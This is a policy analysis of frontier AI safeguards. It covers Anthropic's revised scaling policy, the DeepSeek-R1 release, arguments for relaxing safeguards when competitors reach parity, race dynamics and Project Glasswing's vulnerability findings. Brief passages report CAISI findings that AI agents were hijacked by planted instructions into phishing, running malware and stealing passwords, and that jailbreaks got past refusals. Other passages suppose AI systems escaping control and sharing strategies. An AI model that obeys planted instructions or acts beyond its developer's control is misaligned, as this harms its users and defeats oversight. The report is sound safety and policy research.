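They became more positive after a closer look. They think Anthropic had three options, and they prefer the third. It could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks.

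The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. This mattered on 10 February, when Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic also dropped its commitment that, once a model crossed the old threshold, it would make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Sympathetic readers will conclude that the old threshold had become too vague to use, while critics will conclude that Anthropic removed it just as it was about to take effect.

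More openness is a fair exchange for a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept, provided outsiders can check what it publishes. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic currently sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They wanted more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Since their review, Anthropic has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report, which partly addresses their criticism.

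They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. Meta relaxed its "Stop" and "Do not release" rules six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, but it does not mention Anthropic's policy among its reasons. At the same time, Meta broadened its definition of a dangerous model and promised to publish detailed reports on its releases.

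## The DeepSeek-R1 release and what developers changed afterwards

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. To many people, open models seemed to have suddenly caught up with closed ones. Within three months, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had published safety frameworks under which a competitor's model might affect how the company treated its own. The timing is only weak evidence that R1 led developers to relax their safety policies.

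### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, and rated the two largest as equal to OpenAI's o1-mini. Smaller models run on cheaper machines, so more people could use them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on a school mathematics contest and 49.2% on repairing real software, about the same as o1's 79.2% and 48.9%. o1 was ahead on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%), code editing (61.7% to 53.3%) and short factual questions (47% to 30.1%). DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the test conditions may have differed.

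R1 was much cheaper to use than o1. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1.

The training cost that circulated in January, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1. In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues put the additional cost of R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total is about $5.9 million, not counting staff, earlier research or failed experiments. The training cost helps a developer estimate how many companies could build such a model. It matters less for misuse, because an attacker downloads the finished weights and pays only to run them.

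### Where R1 fell short of parity

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested R1 on 76 tasks that a model has to complete on its own, many of them related to cyberattack or AI research. R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took human experts 35 minutes. This was slightly better than o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a separate set of AI research problems, R1 did about as well as GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and worse than every other leading model METR compared it with.

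The lag at release therefore depended heavily on the test:

| What the tests covered | Closed model at about the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest | o1 (December 2024 version) | About 1 month |
| Autonomous tasks | o1-preview | About 4 months |
| AI research tasks | GPT-4o | About 8 months |

METR put DeepSeek's lag at seven months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but METR is not affiliated with either company.

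The way DeepSeek trained R1 probably explains the unevenness. It rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics and short coding exercises. Guo and colleagues write that they did little of this training on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. METR's tasks require a model to use tools, notice errors and recover from them, and R1 often failed to do so. METR had noticeably improved R1's results by adjusting its test set-up for less than a week, so a determined user might have improved them further.

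The gap on these longer tasks then seems to have grown. When METR tested DeepSeek's models again in June 2025, with a larger set of tasks, it estimated that R1 could handle tasks of about 27 minutes and o1 tasks of 39 minutes. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update, reached 31 minutes, while OpenAI's o3, released in April, reached 92. The leading closed model could thus handle tasks about 3 times as long as DeepSeek's best, up from about 1.5 times. The estimates are rough, with a 95% range of 13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528 and 46 to 169 for o3, but they don't suggest that open models began to catch up quickly after R1.

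### What the safety tests found

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1's safety depended heavily on a filter outside the model. DeepSeek's service flags risky conversations with a list of keywords, then uses V3 to decide whether to withdraw the answer. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without this filter. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score is safer, R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35% without it. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's weak results on this test to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, so the low score overstates the danger.

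The most extensive government test came in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives these main results:

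| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Likelihood that an agent follows an attacker's planted instructions | 12 times as high (R1-0528) | Reference level |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | Best model: V3.1 | Best model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | Best model: V3.1 | One model cost 35% less on average |

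A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, so the first result bears directly on misuse. The second concerns a danger to users, because in CAISI's simulations hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' passwords. A company that builds products on DeepSeek's models should worry about hijacking, but it adds little to the risk that a terrorist will misuse one of the models.

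The announcement also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it showed American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measured gaps deserve more weight than the commentary, and they broadly agree with METR's finding that DeepSeek's models were behind on difficult practical tasks.

The jailbreak result is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, although users can remove even strong ones from an open-weight model. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

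### How markets, governments and developers reacted

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping about $600 billion off its market value, and Broadcom's fell more than 19%, according to Fortune (2025). Investors feared that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. Their reaction gave no evidence of whether R1 could help someone carry out an attack, so developers should not use share prices to measure capability parity.

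Governments mostly worried about data and competition. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned it from government devices. In the United States, the debate was about limits on chip exports to China. Amodei wrote that the controls were slowing companies like DeepSeek. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) countered this kind of argument by suggesting that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, since they pushed its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei had already called for stronger controls in a recent op-ed, so R1 was a new example in an existing campaign.

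Some safety researchers reacted more calmly to R1. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the same month, opens with a note by its chair, Yoshua Bengio, on recent advances. Bengio considered OpenAI's early o3 results the important development and mentioned R1 as a sign that researchers were making this kind of reasoning cheaper.

OpenAI's public response was mainly about speed and openness. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had given that approximate date in December, so R1 does not explain the timing. Altman also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in March he announced plans for an open-weight model. OpenAI later delayed that model for more safety tests, and released gpt-oss in August after the worst-case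 study by Wallace and colleagues.

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard. Williams and colleagues recount that the company had not yet established whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required this standard. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

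### Whether R1 made developers relax

The changes to the safety frameworks began before R1 and had causes unrelated to it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Companies promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks |
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its competitor clause |
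| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind revises its framework; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish their first |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind removes its general clause |

Anthropic made its change three months before R1's release, and before the preview, so R1 cannot have caused it. Anthropic might have anticipated a model like R1, but in that case the cause was its general expectation about competitors.

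Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published when they did because of the Seoul deadline, but each could still have added a sentence after seeing R1. None of the three had an earlier framework to compare, so outsiders can't tell which sentences were new. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had no competitor clause, and the company added one in the version it published about two weeks after R1. Two weeks was enough time to insert a sentence, but the company may equally have agreed on the clause months before.

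OpenAI is the most plausible case of a developer changing its framework because of R1. Its first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause, and OpenAI added one 85 days after R1's release. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) doesn't name DeepSeek or any other competitor, and the clause applies only to models with High or Critical capability. OpenAI rated even o3, which it released the day after the updated framework, below High in biology and cyberattack. R1 did much worse than o3 on METR's tests, so it probably would not have met the clause's condition. OpenAI may have had R1's successors in mind, or it may have followed the example Anthropic set six months earlier.

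On the day DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump became president and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI safety. A company that wanted weaker commitments after January 2025 therefore had at least two possible reasons. Both events affected every American developer at once, so no comparable group of companies experienced only one of them. The frameworks' publication dates can't show which event influenced the companies, but dated drafts or accounts from the people who wrote the frameworks could help.

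A developer can also have a clause that permits weaker safeguards without using it. The evidence that R1 made OpenAI hurry is fairly good, since Altman said so. Hurrying can reduce safety if it leaves less time for testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of the months they once had, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. This is the best evidence for some relaxation of safety practices, but the pressure came from several rivals, and nobody has shown how much of it was due to DeepSeek. No developer is known to have removed a filter or lowered its security because of R1.

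### What the right indicators would have shown

R1's release surprised many people, although DeepSeek had given advance notice. On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of the model online, reported that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised to release open models soon. OpenAI had released o1-preview only 69 days earlier. In a forum post that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one user wrote that they had believed Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think, and called for more people to test the model. Other developers had 61 days to test the preview before the weights came out.

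The next warning came on 26 December, when DeepSeek published V3, the base model for R1, which anyone could then test. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed V3's autonomous abilities level with those of the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about six months older. METR published this only in February, so a developer that waited for outside results would have learned about V3's abilities after R1 was public. A developer that ran its own tests in the last week of December could have found that V3 was about half a year behind on autonomous tasks, and considered this together with the fact that DeepSeek had a training method that greatly improved mathematical performance.

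Under a good set of indicators, the November preview would have triggered testing, and bad enough results would have triggered a rating change. An indicator based only on mathematics scores would have jumped to near parity in January, which could have led a developer to conclude that its own safeguards were pointless. One based on autonomous tasks would have moved modestly. In METR's June measurements, R1 handled tasks about 46% longer than V3 did, and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

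A later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, showed the same difference in relative performance between kinds of test. CAISI found in 2026 that it scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5, but solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

Later open-weight releases have affected ratings mainly by serving as baselines, as R1-0528 did in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. No developer appears to have publicly lowered a closed model's rating because of an open-weight competitor.

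## Whether competitor parity justifies weaker safeguards

Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, such as a biologist with an innocent question. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model, a developer may wonder what its own safeguards still achieve. Williams and colleagues find it intuitively reasonable to relax them in that case, but doubt that a developer could verify that total risk would stay the same. The argument for relaxing needs six premises:

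1. The other model is as capable in the risk area.
2. Its safeguards are weaker.
3. Hostile actors know about it and can switch to it cheaply.
4. Two models together help an attacker no more than one.
5. Risk does not grow with the number of weakly guarded models in use, or of people using them.
6. Relaxing does not change what other developers do.

If all six are true, relaxing adds little or no risk. If even one is false, it may add a lot.

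### Testing the premises

A developer that overestimates a competitor's model will relax its safeguards too soon. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and Williams and colleagues warn that a competitor's published results may be incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. If the weights are open, a developer can run its own tests, but it still has to test the right skill. For example, a developer that relaxed its cyberattack safeguards because of Kimi K3's strong general scores would have given attackers help that Kimi K3 could not provide.

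Open-weight models clearly have weaker safeguards, but a closed competitor is harder to judge. It may keep some safeguards secret, and testers who see only the model's answers can't tell what the company did before release. If a competitor's chatbot answers a dangerous question but the company then suspends the account and calls the police, a tester who sent the question once might record no safeguard. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's reliably.

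Whether attackers refused by one model would switch to another depends on who they are. A professional hacking team follows new releases and could move to an open model within days. Amateurs may not know which model would help them most, and may stay with a famous one. The cell behind the Delhi explosion used ChatGPT, and the rocket builders in Yemen went back to Claude within hours of a test. These cases show that hostile actors use well-known services, but they don't show that those actors would have given up if refused. Williams and colleagues rate two assumptions as questionable: that attackers know about the alternatives, and that switching costs are low. They point out that moving from a closed model to an open one can be particularly costly.

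They think two models probably help an attacker more than one does, and cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) on how attackers can misuse combinations of safe models. Two models with the same average score may have different strengths. An attacker could also use an open model for the openly malicious steps and a closed model for difficult steps that look innocent. Even good filters on the closed model would miss some of those innocent-looking steps, and weaker filters would miss more.

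The premise about the number of deployments seems most likely to hold for planned attacks, since a determined terrorist needs only one helpful model. It is less likely to hold for people who act on impulse. A teenager who drifts into planning violence while talking to a popular chatbot might never have looked for an unrestricted model. If that chatbot's safeguards are weak, it matters a great deal how many people use it daily.

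Economists have modelled how competitors respond to one another's research speed, though not to one another's misuse filters. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which a company that credibly commits to slower, safer development leads its rivals to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the commercial prize. With three equal labs, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value, and speed up if it is worth less.

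These results make it unsafe to assume that competitors would ignore a relaxed filter, though they don't prove that competitors would copy it. OpenAI evidently shares this worry, since its condition about staying more protective than a careless rival is meant, in the wording Stelling and colleagues quote, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

### A switching calculation

Suppose 100 actors attempt a certain attack each year. An open-weight model is as helpful as the developer's own model, and 70 of the actors would use it whatever the developer did. The other 30 would use only the developer's model, which currently refuses to help them. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time with a model's help and 0.5% without.

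**with safeguards: 70 × 2% + 30 × 0.5% = 1.55 successes a year**

**without safeguards: 100 × 2% = 2.0 successes a year**

Removing the safeguards adds 0.45 successes a year, a rise of 29%, even though the two models are equally capable. The general formula is:

**extra successes = actors × share who would not switch × (success with help − success without)**

The result is zero if nobody attempts the attack, if everyone would use the open model anyway, or if a model's help makes no difference. It is also zero if the safeguards never worked, because the remaining 30 actors would already be getting help.

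| Change to the example | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 90 actors use the open model | 1.85 | 2.0 | 8% |
| All 100 use the open model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Success with help is only 1% | 0.85 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Success with help is 0.5%, the same as without | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Half of the other 30 already get past the safeguards | 1.78 | 2.0 | 13% |
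| The 70 use both models and succeed 2.5% of the time | 1.55 | 2.35 | 52% |
| Easier access attracts 10 more actors | 1.55 | 2.2 | 42% |

The example probably overstates the effect of relaxing safeguards because it treats all actors as equally skilled, and people who would not switch are likely to be less capable than those who would. If the 30 who would not switch succeed only 0.5% of the time with help and 0.1% without, removing the safeguards raises expected successes from 1.43 to 1.55, or 8%. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the damage. A developer might tolerate it for minor fraud, but hardly for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

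The share of blocked users who would not switch to a competitor's model matters most. It is also the hardest number to find, because a developer can count the people it blocks but can't see whether they then use another model. Williams and colleagues found nothing in the companies' frameworks about how the companies would make this kind of assessment.

### How the answer differs by type of risk

The calculation applies to misuse, where one model can replace another. It does not carry over to every danger.

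| Risk | Effect of a competitor's weakly guarded model | Case for relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A thief gains little by stealing a model no better than a free one | Fairly strong if the free model is at least as good |
| Misuse | Some attackers no longer need the developer's model | Depends on how many would not switch |
| Accidents | The developer's own users are no safer | Weak |
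| Loss of control | Adds a separate source of danger | Very weak |

Parity justifies relaxing security against theft better than it justifies relaxing other safeguards, and the exemption in the EU Code of Practice reflects this. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes similar reasoning for models that are not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

The security around an old model may also protect the developer's next model, its training methods and its customers' data, so the developer could relax it only if it kept the old model separate from everything else. The case for relaxing security is also weaker when the competitor's model is closed but badly protected, because a thief would still have to steal it.

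Accidents are harms from a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as giving bad medical advice or worsening a user's delusions. A competitor's poor record does not offset the extra accidents a developer causes by lowering its own standards. Suppose a competitor has 20 million users and its chatbot seriously harms 5 per million each year, while the developer has 100 million users and harms 1 per million. Each company harms 100 people a year. If the developer lets its standards fall to the competitor's level, it harms 500, and the total rises from 200 to 600.

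In a loss-of-control event, an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that a second such model could double the probability. If a developer's safeguards keep its own chance at 0.1% while a competitor's is 1%, the combined chance is about 1.1%. If the developer relaxes its safeguards to the competitor's level, the combined chance rises to almost 2%, assuming the two events are independent. The risk could be higher still if escaped systems exchanged code or strategies.

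### The collective action argument

A developer might accept all these objections and still argue that strict safeguards could make the world less safe. This was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

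Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change in Anthropic's policy that followed from this argument. Karnofsky, who led the work on the change, sees no plausible way to protect model weights from the best-resourced states within a couple of years without pausing development or doing something with a similar effect. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

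Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar argument in June. Anthropic said that a pause by one lab would change who leads, while a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop on the same terms and verify one another's compliance.

Gan's model shows why a lab that wants to slow down might not do so alone. Three labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. Each month of delay removes some of this risk but has a cost. Under a rule that binds every lab, a further month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab demands much more:

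**required reduction per month = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds. If there are three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half, the required reduction is 8.25% a month, 33 times the figure under the common rule.

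In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule common to all the labs extends this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. If only one lab slows down, it achieves much less, because the others slow down only partially. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose the model parameter κ to produce the assumed speed, so the results illustrate the incentives and are not a forecast.

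Anthropic's argument works only if it is better for a careful company to lead. There is some evidence that companies differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. But such a grade depends on what a company does. If the company gives up the safeguards that set it apart in order to keep its lead, losing that lead to a competitor would do less harm.

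The argument also depends on competitors continuing even if one developer holds back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported fears among American labs and officials that a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but each does better by defecting. Karnofsky thinks the current situation differs from this because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

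In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about restraint, at least when the danger is large. They model two profit-seeking firms that share a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold back, and at high levels only mutual restraint is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

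Some people in the industry want a common slowdown to be possible. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had asked the US government to help build the tools for one. In September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called for slowing capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support. These statements don't bind the companies, but they make it harder for any of them to claim that its rivals would never cooperate.

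Even if the collective action argument succeeds, it supports relaxing only safeguards burdensome enough to make a company fall behind the frontier. A long pause or security against the strongest states might do that, but a filter for biological weapons requests probably would not. Anthropic makes roughly this distinction, since it still promises its existing biological safeguards unconditionally but does not make the same promise about security against states.

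In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the most likely scenario is that Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safeguards. He expects Anthropic to go ahead in that case as long as it feels sufficiently safer than the competitor. This test would allow Anthropic's standard to fall whenever the competitor's did.

The collective action argument also gives a company reason to work for rules that bind everyone, and it is much less convincing from a company that doesn't push for them. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but in early 2026 they thought Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument required. In June, Amodei called for collective action and announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, with substantial financial backing to follow. This answers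 part of the criticism.

### Race to the bottom, liability and public trust

If developers judge their safeguards against the weakest competitor, the least careful company effectively sets the standard for everyone, which can lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose the 30 actors in the switching example are split equally among three closed developers, and each actor would accept help from only one of them. Each developer that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.15 successes a year. The first raises the total by 9.7%, the second by 8.8% and the third by 8.1%. A rule that allowed any increase below 10% would permit all three decisions, though together they raise the total by 29%.

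If the 30 would use any closed model that helped them, the first developer to relax its safeguards would cause the whole rise. Developers that followed could truthfully say they had added nothing to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments could reason the same way and accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but it is much harder to enforce between countries.

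A company that relaxes its safeguards also takes a legal risk. In many negligence cases, a victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable and would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that once had safeguards against a danger can hardly call it unforeseeable. Its internal analysis of whether to relax them would be further evidence that it knew about the danger.

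Parity is a defence on causation if the attacker would have used another model, not merely if they could have. It therefore doesn't cover the 30 attackers in the example. Help raised their success rate from 0.5% to 2%, so if one of them succeeds after the developer removes its safeguards, there is a 75% chance that the attempt would otherwise have failed, which would meet a "more likely than not" test.

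Even the better defence may fail when several companies contributed to the same harm, as in the asbestos example. It is uncertain whether courts would treat AI developers this way, and a victim would still have to trace the attack to a particular model.

The effect on public trust is harder to predict. A sudden drop in safeguards across the industry would probably cause a backlash, while a gradual one might go unnoticed until an accident or attack drew attention to it. Anthropic lost some people's trust just by weakening its promises about future models. A company that removed protections could expect a stronger reaction, and might find it harder to attract customers and staff who care about safety.

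### What each side has to show

A developer that wants to weaken its safeguards because of a competitor's model should show that the model performs as well as its own on the dangerous tasks themselves, and that using both models helps attackers no more than using the competitor's alone. It should also estimate how many of the people its safeguards now stop would not switch to the competitor's model. A general benchmark and a few successful jailbreaks of that model are not enough. If the developer relies on the collective action argument, it should show how much time or money the particular safeguard takes, and why a less demanding version would not work.

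People who want the developer to keep a safeguard should show that it stops someone. A filter that every serious attacker can get round, and that blocks thousands of legitimate researchers, may not be worth keeping even if no competitor exists. People defending a safeguard also need a realistic answer to what happens if it sets the developer back so far that a careless company takes the lead.

The developer should bear more of the burden of proof, because it has records of blocked requests and test results that outsiders lack. It also gains commercially from relaxing its safeguards, which gives it a reason to overrate a competitor's capabilities and underrate the competitor's safeguards. To justify weaker safeguards against accidents and loss of control, it would have to explain why a competitor's conduct was relevant to those risks at all.

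### Why parity can raise a rating

Parity can lower the value of a developer's safeguards while raising total risk. Before the open-weight release in the switching example, the developer's safeguards denied help to all 100 actors, so the expected number of successes was 0.5 a year. The release raised it to 1.55, although the developer's model and safeguards did not change.

| Situation | Successes with safeguards | Successes without | Successes prevented |
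|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open-weight release | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| After the release | 1.55 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| The developer's next model, with 4% success | 1.55 | 4.0 | 2.45 |

A rating of absolute risk should go up, because attacks have become more likely to succeed. But a developer that looked only at the last column would see that its safeguards had lost 70% of their value, and might relax them.

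Defenders also have less time, because their head start from early access is over. If open models usually follow four to seven months behind, defenders who need a year to prepare for the next model will not be ready when attackers get its equivalent.

Finally, parity makes the developer's next model more important. Suppose that model raises the success rate to 4%, and all 100 actors would use it if they could, including those who had moved to the open model. Its safeguards would then prevent 2.45 successes a year, more than five times as many as those on the current model. A developer that dismantled its filters and dismissed the team that maintains them because the open model had matched its current one might not be able to rebuild them in time for the next.

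## Counting society's defences in a developer's risk rating

Once attackers can use an open-weight model, protection depends more on software makers, DNA suppliers, hospitals and police. A developer that counts this protection lowers its own risk rating by an amount called a credit. If attacks would cause $100 million of damage a year without these outside defences, and the defences would prevent 30% of it, the credit is 30% and $70 million of annual risk remains.

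A developer can easily count the same defence twice. Losses from past attacks already reflect the defences that worked at the time, so if it bases its estimate on those losses, it can claim credit only for later improvements.

### Four kinds of defence

Some defences prevent an attack, while others detect it, respond to it or help people recover.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
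| Prevent | A software maker fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it | A DNA supplier refuses an order for part of a dangerous virus |
| Detect | Monitoring software notices an intruder | Border agents identify a suspicious sample |
| Respond | A bank blocks a fraudulent transfer | Investigators trace the DNA through a supplier's records |
| Recover | A hospital restores its files from backups | Health services vaccinate the public |

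Detection alone should not lower a risk rating, because it stops an intrusion only if someone acts on the alarm. If monitoring detects 60% of intrusions and staff respond in time to stop half of those, the two defences together stop 30%.

The biological defences are less developed than the table suggests. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border agents can seize suspect material but have no standard protocols for identifying it. Many large DNA suppliers keep order records voluntarily, and GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that such records could expose a threat even when each sequence looked harmless on its own. Recovery is also slow. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

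### The adaptation period

The adaptation period is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Defenders can use it to fix the weaknesses that the new capability would let attackers exploit. Its length depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For building software attacks, it lasted about 140 days, from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

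Anthropic tried to use this time through Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out 12 weeks later, so even a defender who had planned for 6 months would have had less than half that time.

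The partners quickly found many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first month, reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

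Those totals count flaws found, and most partners don't publish how many they have fixed. The best public evidence on repairs comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The first column below comes from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard posted on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and the second comes from the dashboard as Anthropic (2026) last updated it.

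| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw.

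The backlog probably overstates the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some are false alarms, and many are too recent for a fix to be likely. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But the programme has added work for maintainers who were already overloaded, and several have asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities.

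VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number measures repairs better, but it is still only an eighth of the reported flaws.

In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it did not change the details. But outsiders can't yet judge how serious most of the findings are.

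Organisations fix their own code faster. Business customers using an older, publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Early access therefore seems most useful to defenders who can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to users without waiting for anyone else.

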